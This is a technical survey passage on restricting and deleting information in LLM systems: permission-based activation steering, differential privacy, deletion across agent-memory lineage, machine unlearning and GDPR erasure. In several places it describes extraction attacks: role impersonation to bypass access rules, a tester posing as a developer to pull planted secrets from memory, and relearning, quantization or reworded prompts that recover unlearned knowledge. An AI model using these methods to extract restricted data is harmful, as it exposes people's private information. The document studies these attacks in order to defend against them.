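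Other groups are working on similar designs. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues on IBM's developer site, describes a framework that chooses adapters based on the user's role. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explores building removable modules into a model during its original training instead of adding them afterwards.

### Steering the model according to permissions

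Two papers from 2026 describe methods that keep one model for everyone and change how it behaves for each user. Both methods work on the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. When a prompt identifies the user as an HR employee, the activations differ in a fairly consistent way from those for the same question from an engineer.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use these differences without any further training. They average the activations from sample questions for each department to get an *anchor*. When Bob asks something, the software measures how far the activations h are from the engineering anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes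 the activations:

new h = h + α(c − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h)

Here c is the anchor for Bob's department and the cⱼ are the anchors for departments he isn't authorised for. The first term pulls the activations towards engineering, and the second pushes them away from the others. The numbers α and β set the strength of each term.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three small models with questions from five made-up departments. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded in 8% to 10% of cases, compared with about 28% to 31% when the access rules were only in the prompt. The method made answers take 10% to 25% longer. For ordinary questions, the main measure of violations counted terms restricted to other departments, so it would probably miss a paraphrase or a figure such as €160,000 that reveals a salary indirectly.

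*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same researchers, trains a small correction for each permission level. The researchers found that most of the difference between permission levels lies in a few directions in the model's activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT changes the activations only along such directions, which should leave the model's other abilities mostly intact.

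PERMIT was tested on hospital records, with four roles and four permission levels for each. The F1 score here measures how accurately and completely the model gave the information it was allowed to give.

| Method | Leaks, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Leaks, Qwen 2.5 7B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
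| PERMIT, better version | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

With prompts designed to get around the rules, PERMIT leaked in 1% of cases on Llama. These are good results, but they are weak evidence about fine-tuned models, because the restricted records were in the prompt and neither paper tested a model trained on restricted data. The experiments can't show whether a fact spread through the weights is harder or easier to suppress than one in the prompt.

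#### Why the strict camp isn't satisfied

Jayaraman and colleagues treat access control as all or nothing, so a method that usually works doesn't qualify. Suppose each of Bob's attempts has an independent 1% chance of revealing the salary. After 100 attempts, which an employee could make in an afternoon, his chance of having seen it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Sun and colleagues reply that dividing models or adapters by permission scales poorly as the number of roles grows. They also point out that controlling what a model can access doesn't control how it uses what is already in the prompt. A hospital may want a doctor and an accountant who ask about the same record to get different parts of it, which is awkward to arrange with adapters.

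The second point is fair, though ordinary software could often remove the restricted fields before the model sees the record. For weights, the strict camp seems to have the better argument, since Bob can keep asking and the company cannot remove a single fact from how the model behaves for him. Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. A company could use adapters to keep the weights trained on salary data away from Bob, and steering to reduce mistakes with the remaining material.

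### Limiting leaks with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Training software usually achieves it by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible trained models. In its simplest form, the condition is:

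P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether the record was in the training set. With ε = 1, including the record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely.

Unlike steering, this provably limits leakage however many questions Bob asks, though some information can still leak. Bhatt and colleagues object that ε often has to be large for the model to remain useful, and that the standard guarantee covers single records, while a company's secrets tend to be spread across many related ones. For a group of k records, the factor becomes e^(kε). If the starting salary appears in ten offer letters and ε is 1, the limit rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection.

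A company can set ε low enough to protect all ten letters together, but then the model learns very little from them. That may be acceptable if the aim is to teach the model how the company writes offer letters. It doesn't help if Alice wants to get the starting salary from the model, because differential privacy hides the figure from her as well as from Bob. Access control requires different answers for Alice and Bob, but differential privacy applies the same protection to every user.

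### Training on classified data

The same problem arises in government. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to train AI models on classified data, which raised the concern that people with different clearances might share one model.

Under the all-documents rule, such a model would be open only to people authorised to read every report in its training set. If the training data covered enough categories, very few people could use it.

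Separate adapters would let more people share a base model. However, Jayaraman and colleagues say their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies of domains with arbitrary overlaps, and military labels, with their levels and many categories, fit that description closely. Steering would scale better, but even PERMIT's 1% leak rate under attack would be hard to accept for Top Secret material. For data with many different sets of readers, it is probably safer to keep the documents out of the weights and retrieve them when someone with the right clearance asks.

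## Deleting a source and the memories derived from it

When someone asks an agent to forget a message, the agent also has to deal with everything it wrote from that message. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant her new door code, 74200. By the end of the day, the agent has stored the code twice, once in its daily summary and once as a separate fact. A week later, it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile. If Alice then deletes her message, the code remains in the fact, the summary and the profile entry.

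More copies of the deleted data remain in the files where the software stores its memories. A database may leave a deleted row's bytes in place until something overwrites them. The vector index may hold embeddings that are marked as deleted but not yet removed, and a backup made before the deletion still contains all the deleted data.

Ameur and colleagues read the code of version 2.2.1 of the memory software mem0 and found that deleting a memory copies its old text into a history table. They gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for memories on those topics and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk.

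Whether a deletion worked therefore depends on what access a person has. Most people can only ask the assistant questions, but an administrator or someone who has stolen a backup can read the files.

### Deleting the message but not its summary

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* measures what someone can learn from an agent's memory by questioning the agent. A tester plants random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in chat histories, and the agent builds its memory from those histories. It stores the original messages, a list of key facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. The tester then tries to get the code by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembers about the user, or posing as a developer who needs a debug report.

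The paper compares five ways of responding to a request to forget a code:

| Mode | Original messages | Summaries and key facts |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Original only | Code removed from the text, old embeddings kept | Unchanged |
| Summarise again | Code removed, new embeddings | A model writes them again from the cleaned messages |
| Full purge | Code removed, new embeddings | Code removed, new embeddings, empty entries dropped |
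| Redaction | "[REDACTED]" in place of the code, new embeddings | The same |

When the agent stored key facts, removing the code from only the original messages left it recoverable in 21% of cases with Google's Gemma 3 12B and 22% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's rate was the same with no deletion. The other codes were unrecoverable only because the model had left them out of the key facts. All three modes that also changed the derived text reduced the rate to zero.

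The deletion test covered only 50 chat histories, and the software had the exact string to remove. If Alice asks an agent to forget what she said about her health, there is no such string. The test also counted a leak only if the agent repeated the code exactly, so it would miss a paraphrase.

In a larger test on 500 histories, storing key facts instead of full messages cut the share of codes the tester extracted by about 60%, from 73% to 29% with Gemma and from 70% to 28% with GPT-4o-mini. The agent's recall of useful personal details fell by about five percentage points. However, the paper finds that summarising removes random strings and tends to keep facts a model can paraphrase, so a diagnosis or a salary would probably survive more often than a random code.

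### Requests that never reach the memory

Those experiments called the deletion function directly. Users normally type a request into the chat, and the memory software has to recognise and act on it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 requests in 50 made-up conversation histories. Each history has a second version without the requests, so an agent gets no credit for forgetting something it never stored.

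One study tested six memory systems with up to three language models each. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information it was asked to delete, even in response to trick questions, while still remembering three unrelated facts and being able to learn a similar new fact later. The best combination of system and model passed on two of 135 deletion requests (1.5%), and most combinations passed on none.

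The standard is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole request. But the systems also did poorly on the simplest part of the test, where someone just asks for the deleted fact. They responded correctly to between 7% and 41% of those questions.

A request to forget something often leaves the stored information unchanged. A basic retrieval system stores "please forget my address" as one more message. SimpleMem turns each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a later request can't change them. Mem0 can delete memories, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it scored 8.5% on forgetting, and its wrong answers usually repeated the information it was supposed to forget word for word.

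Other systems delete too much. With the same model, LangMem scored 38% on forgetting but only 20% on keeping unrelated facts. It had deleted details that nobody asked it to forget, such as a user's street address. The 20% score is also low partly because LangMem often failed to store facts when using this model.

Replacing a fact worked better than removing one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value often remained in memory, and trick questions could retrieve it.

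### Which memories count as derived

To delete the right memories, the software needs a rule for deciding what each one came from. Ameur and colleagues compare two:

- **Sound rule:** the parents of a memory are all the items the model had in its prompt when it wrote the memory. These include new messages, recent messages shown for context and every older memory that a search returned.
- **Attributed rule:** the parents are only the items that seem to have influenced the memory. In the experiments, these are the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's embedding.

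Only the sound rule guarantees that everything a message could have influenced is in its lineage closure. The proof goes through the memories in the order the agent wrote them. If a memory is outside the closure of Alice's message, its parents must be too, because any memory with a parent in the closure is also in it. Earlier steps have shown that the parents' content doesn't depend on the message. The parents were the model's only input when it wrote the memory, so the memory doesn't depend on the message either.

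This argument fails under the attributed rule because the model's input also included items that the rule left out. If the model copied the door code from one of those items, the memory contains the code but isn't in the closure.

The proof assumes that the sources are independent. If Alice repeated the code in another message, deleting one message doesn't remove the code. The proof also doesn't cover what the model's weights already contain, or copies that left the system before the deletion request.

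### One key for a whole family of memories

Ameur and colleagues use this record in a system called Linera, which encrypts every item and makes the key of each derived memory depend on its parents' keys. Each item has a public random tag t, and the system holds one secret, S:

key(source) = F(S, t)

key(derived memory) = H(key(parent 1), …, key(parent m), F(S, t))

H is a standard function that mixes its inputs into a new key, which nobody can compute without all of the inputs. F is a *puncturable pseudorandom function*, which means the software can change S so that F stops working for one chosen tag but still works for all the others.

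F does this with a tree of secret values called seeds. Hashing a seed produces its two children, so anyone with the root seed can compute every leaf. Each leaf is the value of F for one tag. To *puncture* S at a tag, the software deletes the root and keeps only the seeds that branch off the path to that tag's leaf. It can still compute every other leaf, but it can't recover the deleted one because that would require running the hash function backwards. Tags have 32 bits, so each puncture adds at most 32 seeds to S.

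When Alice deletes her message, the software punctures S at the message's tag, so nobody can compute the message's key anymore. Computing the keys of the fact and the summary requires that key, and computing the profile entry's key requires the summary's. The message, fact, summary and profile entry therefore all become unreadable at once. The software doesn't have to find them, and this works even if they are in a backup that it can't change.

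The same design suits Carol's summary of the salary file and the roadmap. The summary's key would depend on both files, so deleting either one would make the summary unreadable. Linera's design also protects old copies better than the epoch keys Chakraborttii and colleagues propose for soft-deleted embeddings, because it encrypts everything from the start rather than only at deletion.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker didn't get S before the deletion. If the company's February backup includes S, a thief can use that copy to read everything deleted since. The company therefore has to keep S out of ordinary backups, and Ameur and colleagues suggest storing it in a hardware security module. Even without S, a thief can see how many memories came from the deleted message, how large they were and when the agent wrote them, but not what they contained.

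#### What a thief could recover

In the largest experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 wrote memories from ten long conversations totaling 5,953 messages. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, and then asked each system to forget the messages containing them. The simulated thief has every file and all current keys. The table counts the secrets about which the thief learned anything, whether the exact code or just the topic.

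| Deletion method | Memories from whole sessions | Memories from four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| A separate key for each item, or epoch keys | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 |

With separate keys, the deleted messages are unreadable, and all 67 leaks come from text the model wrote. In 60 of them, the model had copied the exact secret into a derived memory.

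The gap is so large partly because the deletions in the first two rows of the table remove only the original message. A system that also found and deleted the derived memories would leave fewer readable copies, although ordinary deletion would still leave old text in backups and unused database space. The paper doesn't test ordinary deletion of both the message and its derived memories.

### The fan-in law

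The sound rule also erases memories unrelated to the secret, because the deleted message was in the model's prompt when it wrote them. The number of memories erased depends on *fan-in*, the number of source messages each memory derives from, either directly or through older memories the model read.

Suppose users delete a random share p of all messages. A memory with fan-in f survives only if none of its f messages is among them. Each message remains with probability 1 − p, so the memory survives with probability (1 − p)ᶠ, and the expected share of memories erased is:

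1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If the model writes memories from four messages at a time and reads no older memories, each memory draws on 3.8 messages on average (its fan-in). Deleting 1% of messages should erase 1 − 0.99³·⁸ = 3.7% of the derived memories, and Ameur and colleagues measured 3.8%. For a 10% deletion, the formula gives 33.0%, and they measured 32.7%.

The other setup writes a summary and several facts for each session and also reads related older memories. Its average fan-in is 181.5, for which the formula gives 84%. The paper predicts a lower figure, 77.2%, because it applies the formula to each memory's own fan-in and then averages the results. It measured 73.0%.

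When fan-ins are uneven, the system erases fewer memories than the average fan-in would suggest, because the chance of survival falls steeply at first as fan-in rises and then levels off near zero. Suppose half of the memories have a fan-in of 20 and half have 343, which averages 181.5. If the system deletes 1% of sources, 82% of the first half and 3% of the second survive, so it erases about 57% of the memories, compared with 84% if every memory had a fan-in of 181.5.

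For one person, a deletion rate of 1% means deleting only about six messages, since the conversations average about 600. Deleting those six would typically destroy nearly three-quarters of what the agent had written about that person.

### The cost in answers and two remedies

Ameur and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking the agent questions whose answers were in messages nobody had deleted. The agent could use only its derived memories. Its answers were scored by F1, here the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, out of 100.

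| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| After deleting 1% of messages | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| After deleting 10% of messages | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| The same, after rewriting lost memories | 27.3 | 31.9 |

One remedy is to rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages, which brought the scores back to about where they started. When whole sessions were summarised, a 1% deletion meant summarising 169 of them again, which took 19 minutes.

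The other remedy is to show the model less text at a time. In these tests, this had no downside and even improved answers before any deletion. But it probably wouldn't suit every task. The assistant could write "Staffing the June launch adds €160,000 a year in pay" only because it saw information from two files together, and a model that reads four messages at a time would miss many such connections.

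The model is also more likely to copy details word for word when it reads small windows of text instead of whole sessions. It copied 68 of the 71 exact secrets into derived memories when it read small windows, compared with 60 when it read whole sessions. A company that adopted small windows without tracking lineage would therefore make its deletion problem slightly worse.

Existing software may need changes before either remedy is practical. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages by default, so under the sound rule almost every memory written shortly after a deleted message counts as derived from it. In a test with 60 messages, forgetting those that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories.

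The encryption is fast. With a million stored items and short lineage chains, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds. The tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might copy secrets more or less often, which would change how much the other methods leak. Linera's guarantee holds for any model, as long as the software records everything in the prompt. If a tool reads memory without going through that software, the record is incomplete and some derived memories stay readable after the source is deleted.

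### Secrets that other records still reveal

Deleting a source and everything derived from it (its lineage closure) may still leave the information recoverable. Suppose Alice deletes the salary file, the summary, the memory entry and everything else made from the file. Anyone who reads both the budget sheet and the welcome note can still work out the €80,000. Lineage records would not connect these two documents to the salary file, because neither was made from it.

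*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agent memory handles such cases. It used long simulated conversations containing 456 secrets, each of which was also revealed by combining other messages that were harmless alone. For example, a contract names a firm, a public filing names the firm's owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse.

Zhang and colleagues first deleted the messages that stated a secret, along with everything derived from them. The assistants then answered noticeably fewer questions about the secrets correctly. Most of the failures occurred because the search step hadn't found the right messages, which a differently worded question might have found. When the researchers gave the same model all the surviving evidence directly, it recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets.

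They also tried deleting ten more messages per secret, chosen by a language model from twenty search results. Removing three messages would have been enough on average, and five at most. Even so, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, often because the search results didn't include the messages that needed to be deleted.

These results show that an assistant's failure to answer is poor evidence of deletion. They don't show how often real secrets leave such traces in other records, because Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to do so. If someone could infer the deleted information from other records, a company would also have to decide which of those records to remove or restrict, and losing an accurate budget sheet may do more harm than leaving the information inferable.

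### Keeping facts that have other support

Many systems take a simpler approach than encryption. They use lineage to find the affected memories, then delete or rewrite them. Ameur and colleagues say that one of these systems, ForgetAgent, deletes information across the layers of an agent's memory and issues a receipt. The receipt doesn't stop someone from reading a copy that the deletion missed, whereas destroying an encryption key would.

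Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, describe a system that keeps a fact if another source supports it. Stashbird divides conversations into episodes and extracts facts as relations between people or things, such as "June launch – needs – two engineers". Each relation r has a set P(r) of supporting episodes. When someone deletes episode d, the software updates the set:

P(r) ← P(r) without d

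If the relation has no remaining sources, the software deletes it. Otherwise, the relation stays with one fewer source. For example, if Carol mentioned the two engineers on Monday and again on Thursday, deleting Monday's conversation leaves the fact in place. This corresponds to the plus sign in Green and colleagues' provenance formulas, which stands for alternative sources.

Biringa and colleagues tested Stashbird on 263 deletions. It removed every relation that had lost its last source and kept every relation that still had one. Deleting only the source episode left all the unsupported relations in place, while deleting every relation connected to the episode removed relations that still had a source 481 times. The facts and source links came from the datasets' annotations, so the tests show that the deletion procedure works when the links are right, but not how often a model would record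 the wrong links.

That gap is serious because Stashbird's links record fewer dependencies than the sound rule requires. Before extracting facts, Stashbird adds a summary of the whole conversation to the model's prompt, so under the sound rule nearly every relation would depend on nearly every episode. To avoid this, Stashbird treats each relation as derived only from the episodes linked to it.

Deleting an episode also doesn't change the conversation summary or the saved context that Stashbird loads when new messages arrive. If the summary contains the door code, the model could presumably write the code into a new memory after Alice deletes the message.

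Keeping facts that other sources still support makes sense when the deleted source was unreliable or someone withdrew it. But if Alice wants the assistant to forget her door code, she has to delete every conversation that mentions it. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) takes a similar approach to shared memories, counting the links between items. It also checks a blocklist at each retrieval, which could catch copies that aren't linked.

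### Withdrawing memories before repairing them

An agent may go on using outdated memories while the software is still working out what to do with them. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, avoid this by blocking all affected memories first. After a deletion, their system works in four steps:

1. It follows the lineage from the deleted source and withdraws everything it reaches.
2. It checks which of those items it could rebuild from the remaining sources.
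3. It chooses which ones are worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds them and makes each one available again only if it passes a set of checks.

For step 3, each item i has a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds the item and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much weight the cost gets. The system looks for the choice that gives the highest total:

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ

An item can be rebuilt only together with everything it depends on. Suppose λ is 0.3, a daily summary has value 1 and cost 5, and a profile entry that depends on the summary has value 2 and cost 2. The summary scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it isn't worth rebuilding on its own. The profile entry scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Together they score 0.9, so the system rebuilds both. Zhao and colleagues show that a standard graph algorithm finds the exact best set of items to rebuild.

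On two benchmarks, six existing memory systems, including mem0, Zep and A-MEM, left 70% to 90% of the affected items available after a deletion. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the lineage is complete. It restored nearly as many items as rebuilding everything possible, with about 60% of the work. But even full rebuilding restored only 25% of the candidates on one benchmark and 5.5% on the other, because many items couldn't be produced without the deleted source.

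A few missing lineage links can leave many derived items available after their source is deleted. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 18% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 62% did. One missing link can hide a whole chain because the software never reaches anything beyond the gap. In the customer-list simulation described earlier, by contrast, leaks stopped even with a tenth to a quarter of the columns missing from the lineage.

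Zhao and colleagues also tested an agent that had learned a skill through an adapter. Adjusting only the adapter's weights left 83% of the agent's actions dependent on withdrawn information, because old summaries and stored outputs were still available. Withdrawing only the memories reduced that share to zero but barely changed what the adapter had learned, so the agent needed both repairs.

Ding and colleagues find that research on agent memory focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on deleting it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 683 papers, describes the evidence for repairing derived items as sparse, especially after an agent resumes learning. An agent could pass a deletion test and later write the deleted information back into its memory from a copy that nobody found.

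### What ChatGPT deletes

"Forgetting" information can mean no longer using it or deleting it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* distinguishes between the two and cites Kumiho, a memory system that excludes outdated memories from normal searches but keeps them for auditing.

ChatGPT offers both, under controls that a user could easily confuse. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* and OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, they work as follows:

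| What Alice does | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Archives the chat | The chat leaves her main list | The whole chat |
| Deletes the chat | It disappears at once, and OpenAI deletes it from its systems within 30 days | Any separate saved memory, and data covered by legal or de-identification exceptions |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The original source |
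| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | OpenAI deletes the remembered information shown in the memory summary and turns memory off | Past chats |

Alice therefore has to delete both the chat and the memory to get rid of her door code. She can't confirm that it's gone by checking the memory summary, because OpenAI says the summary doesn't necessarily include every detail that ChatGPT can draw on. ChatGPT may also list sources below a personalised answer, such as a past chat, a file or a connected email. If the code is in an email too, Alice would have to deal with that copy separately.

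## Removing deleted data from a trained model, and what the law requires

When Alice deletes the salary file, the company can use lineage to find and erase the summary, the memory entry and the embedding. Removing the file's influence from the fine-tuned model is harder because it is mixed with the roadmap's in the same weights, so there is no separate record to erase.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* why nobody can simply subtract a file's influence from a trained model. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights left by the last. If the software used the salary file at step 100, every later step depends on it a little, including steps that used only the roadmap. Training also involves a lot of randomness, so two runs on the same files produce different weights. Comparing the model with one trained without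 the salary file therefore wouldn't isolate the file's contribution.

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some data had not been in its training set. Bourtoule and colleagues use a strict version of this definition, in which every possible model has to be equally likely either way:

P(model after training on all files and removing one) = P(model after training without that file)

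Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because some influence remains unless ε is zero, in which case the model can't learn from the data at all.

The definition compares procedures, not individual models. Alice can't check a deletion by looking at the weights, because different weights can come from the same data. She has to rely on the company's record of how it trained the model.

### Retraining without the deleted file

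The most reliable method is to remove the file from the training set and retrain the model. For a large general-purpose model, this can be prohibitively expensive. It is much cheaper in the running example because the salary file was only in the fine-tuning data. The company can go back to the base model and fine-tune it on the roadmap alone.

The company also has to remove the file's derivatives from the training set. If someone had added Carol's summary to the fine-tuning data, a model retrained without the salary file could still learn the €80,000 from the summary.

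Bourtoule and colleagues propose a cheaper form of retraining called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Split the training data into separate *shards*, with each item in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, run all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

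The company trains only one of the models on any given item. When someone deletes an item, the company retrains that model from the last weights it saved before training on the slice that contained the item.

Suppose the company uses 20 equal shards and no slices. One deletion means retraining on one shard, or 5% of the data. If K deletions fall at random across S shards and the company handles them together, the expected share of the data it has to retrain on is approximately:

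1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

With 20 deletions, a given shard has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of containing none of the deleted data. The company therefore has to retrain on about 64% of the data, or roughly 13 of the 20 shards. The table shows the amount of retraining as a share of one full training run.

| | One large model | 20 shards |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 100% | 5% |
| 20 deletions, handled together | 100% | 64% |
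| 20 deletions, handled one at a time | 2,000% | 100% |

With 20 shards, a batch of 60 deletions requires on average 95% of the computation of full retraining, so sharding saves almost nothing. Dividing each shard into slices helps a little. With R slices per shard, a single deletion takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard, so 50 slices would reduce the computation for one deletion from 5% of full retraining to about 3.4%.

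Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. Retraining was 4.6 times as fast as starting over for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of pictures of digits. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the correct category dropped out of the model's five best guesses for an additional 19% of photos. Accuracy fell this much because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the drop in accuracy in a test on another set of photos.

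If a company can predict which files people will delete, it can put them in the same shard. Twenty deletions from one HR shard would then take 5% of the computation needed to retrain the whole model, if the company handled them together.

These tests used models that choose from a fixed list of answers, which makes voting easy. It is less clear how 20 models should vote on a paragraph. If the salary file and the roadmap were in different shards, no single model would know both the pay and the number of engineers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues also point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that a developer must choose a method like SISA before training. Nobody can apply it afterwards to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3.

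### Deleting an adapter

A company that uses adapters to control access has already isolated its data in a similar way. If it trained one adapter on only the salary file, it can delete that adapter. Training the adapter didn't change the base weights, so the removal is exact and needs no retraining.

If the adapter was also trained on other HR files, the company loses that knowledge too and has to train a new adapter on the remaining files. It also has to find every other adapter trained on the salary file, such as one trained on HR and engineering data together. If someone permanently merged the adapter into the base weights, the company needs a copy of the base model from before the merge.

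### Changing the weights without retraining

*Approximate unlearning* changes a finished model so that it is less likely to produce certain content, without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone. Normal training lowers the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. One of the simplest approximate methods, *gradient ascent*, raises the loss on the text the model should forget:

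new w = w + η × (gradient of the loss on the forgotten text)

Here w stands for the weights and η sets the size of each step. If these steps continue for long enough, the model gets worse at everything, so developers usually also train it on text it should keep. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) treats the text to be forgotten as an answer to avoid, and changes the weights less once that answer has become unlikely. Other methods target the model's activations. *KUDA* (2026), for example, describes one that changes how the model represents the unwanted knowledge.

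Researchers usually judge these methods by asking the model questions. MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, tests whether the model still reproduces a text word for word or answers questions about it, and how well the model does on material it should have kept. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon.

A model that answers badly may still contain the information. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, therefore adds harder tests:

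- **Compression:** store each weight with fewer bits and see whether the answers come back.
- **Relearning:** train the model a little more and compare its progress with that of a model that never saw the deleted data.
- **Probing:** look for traces of the information in the model's activations.

The comparison in the relearning test is essential because any model can learn a fact it is taught. Only unusually fast relearning suggests that the model kept some trace of the deleted data.

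### How the knowledge comes back

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that further training can quickly undo approximate unlearning. The original model, Qwen3-8B, answered 64.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Unlearning by gradient ascent reduced this to 38.9%. Training on a small set of examples from the same field brought the score back to 61.0% after 25 steps and 64.5% after 100. The paper's own unlearning method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps. Some of the recovery may be new learning from the examples, but such a fast return almost to the original score suggests that much of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

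Compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning removed, without any further training. Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, which is called *quantization*. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.31 and both round to 0.3, compression cancels the change. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that many unlearning methods change weights only slightly, to keep the model useful, and that 4-bit rounding often erases these changes. Models compressed to 8 bits, which allows 256 values, generally stayed closer to the uncompressed version.

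In those tests, gradient ascent appeared to keep its effect after 4-bit compression, but it did so by damaging the model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that both gradient ascent and NPO made models nearly useless after compression if nothing protected the knowledge the models should keep.

Sometimes a differently worded prompt is enough to recover knowledge a model has supposedly forgotten. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising certain words recovered an average of 31% to 54% of that knowledge, depending on which of six unlearning methods the researchers had used. This matters most for Bob, who can't retrain or compress the company's model but can ask it as many questions as he likes.

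Newer methods hold up better under compression. In KUDA's results, knowledge did not consistently return after compression to 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports more mixed results for its method. After 4-bit compression, the score for answering questions about forgotten books fell by about 5 points, to 25 out of 100, but the score for forgotten news articles rose from about 19 to 29. The paper counts both as successes, which seems generous for the news articles. At a minimum, a company should test the compressed version that its staff will use.

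### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating removal and suppression as the same goal. *Removal* means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model's weights. *Suppression* means keeping certain content out of the model's answers. Most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress content, and a filter that checks answers before users see them doesn't change the model.

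Suppressing outputs doesn't remove the data from the model. If the company blocks every answer that contains "€80,000", the salary file still influences the weights, and the model can still write that two engineers cost €160,000. The filter also has to store the figure or some way of recognising it.

Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. If the company retrains the model without the salary file but keeps the budget sheet and the welcome note, the model may still be able to work out what an engineer earns. Bogen and colleagues note that a model might infer a person's health from data about similar people combined with what a user types about that person. Deleted information can also return through the prompt. If the search index still holds Carol's summary, the assistant can retrieve it and repeat the salary, even though the model was retrained without the file.

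Approximate methods can be reasonable when the aim is to make disclosure less likely. A public chatbot that sometimes repeats someone's phone number becomes safer if it does so far less often, and retraining the model may be impractical. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits, and suggest that courts and regulators judge suppression by whether the effort was reasonable and how hard the information is to extract afterwards. They note that EU law has accepted something similar for search engines. In a 2019 case, the EU's top court required Google to hide certain links from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

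That argument is weak for the salary file because Bob has a motive to keep asking and it is practical for the company to repeat a small fine-tuning run. Approximate unlearning could still be useful while the company retrains the model.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on this subject, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable person, so the right probably doesn't cover a general statement that engineers start at €80,000, but it does cover the welcome note, which names three engineers.

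The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, summarises the right in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person has withdrawn consent, and there is no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person has successfully objected to the use, or objects to direct marketing.
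- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

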